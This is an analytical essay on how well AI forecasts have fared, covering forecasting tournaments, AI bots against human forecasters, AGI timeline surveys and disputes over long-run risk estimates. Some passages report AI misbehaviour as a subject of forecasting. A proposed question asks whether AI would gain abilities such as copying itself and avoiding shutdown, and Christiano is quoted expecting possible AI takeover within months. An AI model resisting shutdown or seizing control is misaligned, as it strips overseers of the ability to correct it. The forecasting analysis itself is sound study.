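Even an excellent forecaster can score worse on unlikely events than a rule that always predicts no change. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, and the forecaster correctly says 5% for each. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0025 (lower is better). If exactly one happens, the forecaster does slightly better, scoring 0.0475 against the rule's 0.05.

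Participants also expected some technologies to improve sooner than they did. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median specialist predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

The result covers all 38 questions together, most of them unrelated to AI, and it probably doesn't hold for AI benchmarks. Scores on the tournament's three language benchmarks rose further than participants expected. A no-change forecast would have been even lower, so it must have been less accurate than any forecast that predicted part of the rise. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median forecast was also more accurate than a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks. A trend line is harder to beat. For company revenue in the same survey, tripling the correct starting figure would have come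 closer than the median forecast did.

### What a median can cancel

The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend line.

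Combining forecasts helps because people make different mistakes, some too high and some too low. If everyone's errors have the same typical size s, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has a typical error of

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

A large crowd of forecasters is least useful when everyone has overlooked the same development. If 169 people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the error of their average forecast is 55% as large as one person's. With a correlation of 0.8, it is still 90% as large, and recruiting thousands more people would barely reduce it. A median behaves in much the same way. The correlation between participants' errors on AI benchmarks was probably closer to 0.8, since most of them underestimated the same thing.

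### Superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and specialists did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI. Across the three benchmarks and the mathematical olympiad, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while the superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

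The specialists gave each of the four outcomes a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the specialists by 65 to 1. But all four depended on rapid progress in language models. If they amount to a single test, the evidence favours the specialists by closer to the average ratio, a little under 3 to 1.

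The superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the specialists. The superforecasters were also closer on carbon capture. They may expect less technological change than specialists do, whatever the technology. That habit would help them on the geopolitical questions on which most of them earned their reputation, but would make them less accurate about a technology that is improving unusually fast.

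### Todd's ranking of forecasters

Todd's October 2026 comparison covers 18 months and puts the groups in a similar order. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small amount. He suggests that when these leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months.

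That rule is hard to prove wrong because it allows a threefold range. Under it, Dario Amodei's warning of high unemployment within one to five years would cover one to 15 years. Todd also relies on partly different kinds of evidence for the groups he compares. The forecasting panel's experts and superforecasters gave numerical answers to fixed questions, while company leaders mostly made remarks in interviews and essays, and someone has to decide which remarks to count.

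Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on how its terms are defined and measured. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) gathers news that bears on well-known predictions, such as Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Whether he was right depends on whether he meant code at his own company or all the world's code. One item describes a study in which AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review it all. The prediction could therefore come true without the economic effect many listeners would have expected. Another item treats a $20 billion shortfall in OpenAI's revenue as a gap between hype and reality, though the figure probably reflects two ways of counting sales through partners. OpenAI's overestimate of its own growth in late 2026 was a clearer error.

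Todd's choice of questions may also exaggerate how widespread the underestimate was. The AI Digest survey had a fixed list of questions, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judged its median forecast badly low on only one of the five benchmarks. Saying that "almost everyone" underestimated progress is therefore too strong for benchmark scores in 2025, though it fits revenue that year and much of what happened in 2026.

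Hindsight is harder to rule out, because Todd wrote after seeing most of the outcomes and knew which old statements looked good before he compared them. He does report his own failures. Three or four of the projections for the end of 2026 in his March 2025 article were too slow, and about three were on track. He says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards, but many of those later forecasts have yet to resolve.

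The biggest problem with the ranking is that nearly every surprise in those 18 months was that progress was faster than expected, which favours anyone who always expects fast progress, however little they know. AI has not always exceeded forecasters' expectations. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis of 64 AI questions in July 2021 found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Specialists have now outperformed superforecasters in two exercises, but both covered the boom in language models. A period of disappointing AI progress would be a much better test of whether the specialists know more or are just more optimistic.

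### Which of two slopes to extend

A trend line can't show whether a recent acceleration will last. In early 2025, forecasters had several years of data showing slow progress and less than a year showing fast progress. A line fitted to all the data gives a different forecast from one fitted to the latest year, so the important judgement is which period to use.

Todd says that his forecasts were often halfway between the two slopes. Progress then followed the faster one, and he thinks he should also have given more weight to a further acceleration. But forecasting the midpoint was not obviously a mistake. If the old rate of 7 points a year on a capability index and the new rate of 14 each have a 50% chance of applying next year, the expected gain is 10.5 points, halfway between them.

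| Forecast gain | Error if the old rate returns | Error if the new rate lasts | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 24.5 |
| 10.5 points | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| 14 points | 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 24.5 |

All three forecasts have the same average error, and the middle one is best if large errors are especially harmful, but it is certain to be wrong by 3.5 points. For quantities that grow exponentially, the error from compromising grows quickly. For example, a time horizon might double every seven months or every four. If the faster rate lasts, a forecast halfway between the two projections on a logarithmic scale will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after two years.

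To do better, a forecaster needs a reason to think one slope more likely than the other. More data can provide one, but slowly. Suppose random variation moves the index's yearly gain by about 5 points either way. A forecaster who starts at 50% and sees a gain of 14 points in one year should raise the probability of the faster slope to 73%. A second such year should raise it to 88%, but by then most of the benefit of forecasting early is gone.

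Knowing what caused an acceleration can help forecasters judge sooner whether it will continue. The next year's gain will probably be smaller if a company has just fixed a problem that held it back for two years, but it may be larger if AI systems are speeding up research. This kind of reasoning has a mixed record. It led many people to expect a slowdown in the gains from reinforcement learning, and it led Ajeya Cotra to lower her estimate of algorithmic progress when she should have raised it.

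Leaning towards the faster slope helped Todd forecast METR's time horizon. He expected a horizon of six hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, twice what most of the forecasting panel expected, with a range of about five to nine hours. Todd considers his forecast on track, but if the horizon keeps doubling every four months, even his forecast will be too low by half.

### Intervals that are too narrow

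Someone unsure which of two slopes will apply should give an interval wide enough to include the outcomes both predict. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, found that people give intervals that are far too narrow. If uncertainty follows a bell curve, 80% intervals that are half as wide as they should be will contain the outcome only 48% of the time. At a third of the right width, they will contain it 33% of the time.

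Other groups have done much better, including the AI Digest respondents overall and the AI researchers surveyed in 2016. By Alexander's count, the researchers' 90% intervals missed only once, on the video game Angry Birds.

The survey results may look better partly because combining people's forecasts widens the interval. Suppose each researcher's forecast of a date has a standard deviation of two years, and the researchers' central estimates have a standard deviation of six. One researcher's 80% interval reaches 2.6 years on either side of the estimate. Averaging their probability curves gives an interval that reaches about 8 years on either side, because it includes their disagreement as well as their individual uncertainty. A group's combined forecast can therefore be well calibrated even if nearly everyone in the group is overconfident. The disagreement among experts is a useful check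 on any single expert's range.

Todd reports that three of his five formal forecasts were within his intervals and that the other two were much too slow. If those were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time, so five forecasts are too few to show whether his intervals were too narrow.

### AI systems against professional forecasters

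AI systems can now produce forecasts in minutes. Metaculus tests them in a series called FutureEval, which compares a team of the ten best forecasting bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters. To calculate the score, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A negative score means the bots did worse.

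| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Probability bots gave the outcome, relative to professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

Wilson (2026) points out in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from zero. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either side could have a modest lead. The best people still have an edge as individuals. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

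The bots' results also show a limit to combining forecasts. The team of ten scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Adding a forecaster helps if it is about as good as the others and makes different mistakes, but hundreds of weaker forecasters can outweigh the best ones.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind about these systems. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and by August 2026 he thought they were close. He works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in the matter, but the standings he cites are public. Bots then held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and machines, and in September they finished first and second.

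### The dispute over ForecastBench

The claim that AI systems had matched superforecasters came from a different test, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. For the leading system, made by Cassi AI, the institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis that it is exactly as accurate as superforecasters. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the values are between 0.14 and 0.16. These values indicate no clear difference in accuracy, which is weaker than showing that none exists. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

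*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the superforecasters answered the questions once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. It also objects that many of the questions were about topics such as sports statistics and temperature records, which resemble data series more than the novel problems that clients bring. These are good reasons to doubt that AI has matched superforecasters at their best, but they don't undermine the narrower claim that AI has caught up with what individual superforecasters did in 2024.

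Good Judgment also pointed to a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market but, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The cut came, but the superforecasters' certainty improved their score only slightly. A forecast of 92% scored 0.006 on the Brier scale and theirs scored 0. If the cut had not come, they would have received the worst possible score.

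The company added that Metaculus's professionals had led the bots "by a large margin" in every contest. That was a fair description of 2024 and early 2025, but the margin had nearly disappeared by spring 2026.

### Beating the price on the page

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from markets, and entrants can see the market's probability when they answer them. For one-off events, that probability serves as the baseline in place of a trend line, and forecasters show skill by improving on it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entrants with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse and, after correcting for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

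The allowance matters because some entrants will look good by luck. Dominus identified 90 whose true advantage over the market could plausibly be zero. If it was zero for all of them, about two should still pass an ordinary significance test, and two did: Cassi AI's system and the median superforecaster. Dominus gives those two somewhat more credit than chance alone would suggest because the earlier dispute had already singled them out. On 57 questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, which gives the superforecasters a skill score of 0.17 against the market.

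The comparison is a little unfair to the entrants because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the price they saw was ten days older and less accurate. About a quarter of the entries on the public leaderboard were more accurate than the older price, though Dominus did not test whether those individual leads were significant.

Models score much higher when they are given the market price. ForecastBench runs some models with and without it and reports results on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Without the price, the models typically scored 51.5. With it they scored 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have earned by copying the price unchanged. These models were simpler than the best entrants, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best AI forecasters can do.

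Good Judgment says in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI. That could be true even if bots become more accurate than individual people, as long as bots and people make different mistakes. But their mistakes are likely to be similar when both start from the same market price.

### AI forecasters on questions about AI

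These contests mix AI with politics, sport, finance and other subjects, so a bot's total score is weak evidence of how well it forecasts AI. A bot that forecasts interest rates or elections well may not forecast AI well, just as superforecasters' success in geopolitics did not carry over to forecasting AI benchmark results.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July 2026 that people on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that summer's Metaculus Cup and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030. A bot won that summer. The 15% forecast had a Brier score of 0.72, better than the score of 1 from assuming that people would keep winning. The low forecast may still have been reasonable, because luck has a large influence on who wins a single contest of about fifty questions.

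Astral Codex Ten also tried AI forecasters on a longer-range question, the chance that the US and China would sign a treaty to slow AI development and verify it by monitoring data centres. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's estimated 2.2%. The blog's author, whose political allies are campaigning for such a treaty, rejected these estimates. He argued that the systems had done well on ordinary questions about the next few months but might be much worse at predicting strange events years away, and that AI experts had previously predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. He admitted that this was a convenient time for him to start doubting the systems. The closeness of the two estimates doesn't show that they are right, because the systems may share the same training data, sources and bias towards the status quo.

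## Human-level AI and other questions that cannot yet be scored

The best-known AI forecasts are about when human-level AI will arrive, how quickly it will overtake people, and whether it will cause a catastrophe. Nobody has a track record on these questions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, the field has no resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration.

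Human-level AI can arrive only once, so even its arrival would give forecasters a single outcome to score. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The years that have passed so far are weak evidence of which forecasts are better. In 2016, AI researchers gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2025, and it did not arrive. That outcome favours someone who had said 1% over the researchers by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.90). *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) recounts that Donald Michie polled people at a London lecture series in 1972, and that most expected human-level machine intelligence to take at least 50 years. They were right, but someone who assumed no change would also have been right.

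### Four milestones

In October 2026 the State of AI Report ended its list of forecasts for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post, objects that this is the only forecast on the list without a definition, so the report will have to choose one when it grades the forecast. Other groups define their milestones, but their definitions differ.

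| Milestone | What has to be true | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (researcher survey, 2023) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
| AGI (LEAP panel, spring 2026) | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
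| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. The last milestone requires more ability than LEAP's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it decades sooner than the LEAP panel expects AGI. Part of the gap may be because the panel answered six months earlier. But the RAND study notes that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

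Even a precise definition may be hard to apply. No company is likely to have to choose between using only AI researchers and only human ones, so someone will have to guess which it would prefer. LEAP's panellists resolve its question by vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also describes the threshold in two ways. The main text requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote refers to beating the top human performance, a much higher standard.

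LEAP's date of 2050 is also easy to misread because it is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the median year if they do. Together these answers imply a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, rising to 50% only in the late 2050s.

### How the researchers' dates have moved

Grace's surveys asked separately when machines would surpass people at every task and in every occupation. Grace and colleagues give these results:

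| Survey | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for tasks barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years closer in the following year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's, so the new sample probably doesn't explain the change.

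Other surveys suggest that the dates have fluctuated more than converged. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median date between 2040 and 2050 for even odds, so the 2023 result returned to an earlier range. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported a date of 2060 from a separate survey in 2019. They also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. That small group's combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the 14-year shift was not statistically significant.

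The gap between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations is harder to defend than any of these shifts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the gap in the first survey, and it has reappeared in every survey since. If machines can do every task, they can do the tasks that make up every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the organisers assigned them at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

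Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that machines would take over late, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. The 69-year gap in 2023 is about five times as large as the 13-year shift.

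Questions about how quickly change would come produce similar differences. In 2023, respondents' median answers were a 20% chance of explosive technological improvement worldwide within two years of machines surpassing people at every task, and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything by then. For 30 years afterwards, the medians were 80% and 60%. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because the two outcomes aren't the same.

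The format of an answer can matter even more than the wording of the question, because few people have a stable number in mind for something like the chance of human extinction by 2100. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of that chance was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X".

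### Revisions in 2026

LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 that was in the panel's first survey. Panellists rated the effect on a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a level 7 technology, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups shrank by about half in nine months. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

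The same wave included a question that will resolve much sooner, about METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so these answers imply a doubling time of well over two years. At the recent doubling time of about four months, the same increase would take five months. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, earlier than the experts did, but this still implied a sharp slowdown. If an expert's date for AGI assumes progress this slow, that assumption is doubtful.

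*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks prominent individual forecasters' published dates for AGI, which generally moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Such revisions can be reasonable, but a forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now.

METR's November report on Anthropic prompted the largest recent revision, moving some forecasts by a year or more. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI 2027 group, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. After the report, he and his colleagues all expected one in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) collected other reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano thought that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, but many sceptics remained.

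### Short-run accuracy and long-run belief

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the people who forecast the next few years well had also held similar views about the rest of the century, those views would deserve more weight.

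The tournament therefore can't show whose risk estimates to trust. Forecasting skill may still be useful over long periods, because the tournament compared accuracy with belief, and nobody can measure long-run accuracy until the outcomes are known.

The test was also weak because the groups' accuracy differed so little that ranking participants by score may mostly rank them by luck. Noise of this kind shrinks a correlation:

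Observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of variation in scores due to lasting skill)

If the true correlation between skill and belief were 0.3, but skill accounted for only a fifth of the variation in scores, the observed correlation would be about 0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from zero, so the tournament could easily have missed a real relationship.

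Pooling the questions may also have hidden a difference in accuracy between forecasters who were more and less worried about AI. The specialists gave higher probabilities to the AI progress that occurred, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were also more worried about AI in the long run. The more worried forecasters would probably have scored better on a test that used only AI questions, but this would be weak evidence because those questions captured little more than one surprise about language models.

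All the questions in the 2025 AI Digest survey were about AI, but the results didn't separate the two sides either. The respondents forecast benchmarks well, and the AI Futures Project drew what it called a naive inference from this in favour of their median date for human-level AI, 2030. But respondents with later dates had forecast about as well. Epoch AI explains that people can agree about next year's benchmarks and disagree about what will follow. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, differ in this way, and Erdil's timeline is decades long.

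The next results from the 2022 tournament, due in 2030, may be just as one-sided. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

### Near-term questions that could change minds

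Another approach is to look for questions whose answers would change long-run beliefs. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read, debated and proposed questions that would mostly resolve by 2030. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

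To judge a question, the researchers calculated how much its answer would change each person's estimate of the risk. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that a question will resolve yes. They would lower their estimate to 6.2% after a yes and raise it to 29.7% after a no. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 25%, because a consistent forecaster can't expect their estimate to rise or fall on average. The answer is still worth waiting for because it will change the estimate by either 18.8 or 4.7 points.

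One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. They point out that if a single question could settle such a deep disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

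The two sides also agreed on more than their risk estimates suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The answers to questions that resolve by 2030 can provide little evidence about what will happen in 2450.

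Conditional questions may reveal more about the speed of onset. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Such a forecast can be scored only if the condition is met, but people who disagree about the conditional probability differ about the consequences of automating research as well as its date.

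### Forecasting other people's forecasts

Organisers can also score people on how well they predict the answers of a skilled group. They can calculate the score as soon as the group answers, even if the event is a century away. The method works if everyone expects the group to reason carefully, because the best way to predict its answers is then to reason carefully too.

It fails when a forecaster thinks the group is wrong. Someone who believes a risk is 20% but expects the group to say 1% will score best by answering 1%. The method therefore rewards knowledge of prevailing opinion and gives people with unusual views a reason to hide them. LEAP's vote on AGI has a milder form of this problem, because the voters will at least have seen what AI can do by then. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both of their groups, one of the most informative questions was whether members' own peers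 would change their minds, so opinions about AI risk may be even less independent than they look.

### Models with inputs that can be checked

A model that forecasts a date can be partly tested before that date arrives if its inputs are measurable. Cotra's Biological Anchors model put human-level AI in the 2050s, and Davidson's successor model put it in 2043. When John Crox replaced Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, the date moved to 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten. A forecast that is only an opinion can't be corrected this way because it gives no inputs to measure.

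The correction is progress, but it doesn't prove the new date is right. Crox could check the growth of effective compute, but nobody can yet check how much of it human-level AI requires. Astral Codex Ten regards 2030 as plausible partly because it matches current opinion, which is also unproven.

The AI Futures Project's model has the same weakness. It originally used METR's time horizon to forecast when AI would automate programming, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the project doesn't know which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would be. In early 2026 Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so more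 than a third of the revision comes from a judgement that no measurement could confirm.

In November, Lifland and colleagues compared several simpler methods, including extrapolations of AI's judgement about research and of the share of Anthropic's work that is automated. These methods and their main model gave dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, so all of them will have been wrong if no such system exists by the end of 2028. Several of the methods rely on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

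### Whether such forecasts are worth making

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. They say that AI catastrophe has no set of similar past events, like the accident records insurers use to estimate the risk of a car crash, and no tested theory like the one astronomers use to calculate the risk of an asteroid impact. The estimates are therefore, in their view, only personal judgements expressed as numbers, and they think governments should not use them to justify burdensome restrictions.

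They add that a good record on ordinary questions can't validate estimates of tiny risks, because overstating such risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. If the true chance were one in a million, about 300 independent questions would have to resolve "no" before forecasts of 1% looked doubtful by the usual statistical standard. The 750,000-fold effect of answer format also supports their case. Their argument is weaker against forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, because some inputs to those forecasts can be measured.

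Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Biological Anchors for another reason. He expected researchers to discover methods that no estimate of computing power or algorithmic progress could anticipate. Similarly, nobody in 1900 could have built an aeroplane by making existing machines a little more efficient. Combining many rough guesses works when each is only slightly wrong. If five factors are each typically off by a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of about five. But if one factor is off by a factor of a thousand because the forecaster has missed a whole method, the result will be badly wrong however carefully the other four are estimated.

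Astral Codex Ten replies that no such upheaval has happened, and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. Critics respond that reasoning models are the kind of method Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky had also argued that human-level AI would come before the 2050s, either because existing methods would succeed sooner than Cotra expected or because researchers would find better ones. Astral Codex Ten considers this reasoning basically right. But human-level AI had not arrived when it made that judgment, so neither Yudkowsky's forecast nor Cotra's has been scored yet.

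Yudkowsky's argument also undermines a common response to uncertain forecasts, which is to carry on as if nothing unusual will happen. If unforeseen methods can break a trend, an event could come earlier than expected as well as later. Uncertainty therefore widens the range of dates in both directions, though it doesn't show that early and late dates are equally likely.

The RAND study proposes that governments prepare for early human-level AI the way military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. It suggests choosing observable events in advance that would prompt a review of plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. Governments wouldn't need a trustworthy date for human-level AI to plan this way, but someone would have to measure those events reliably.
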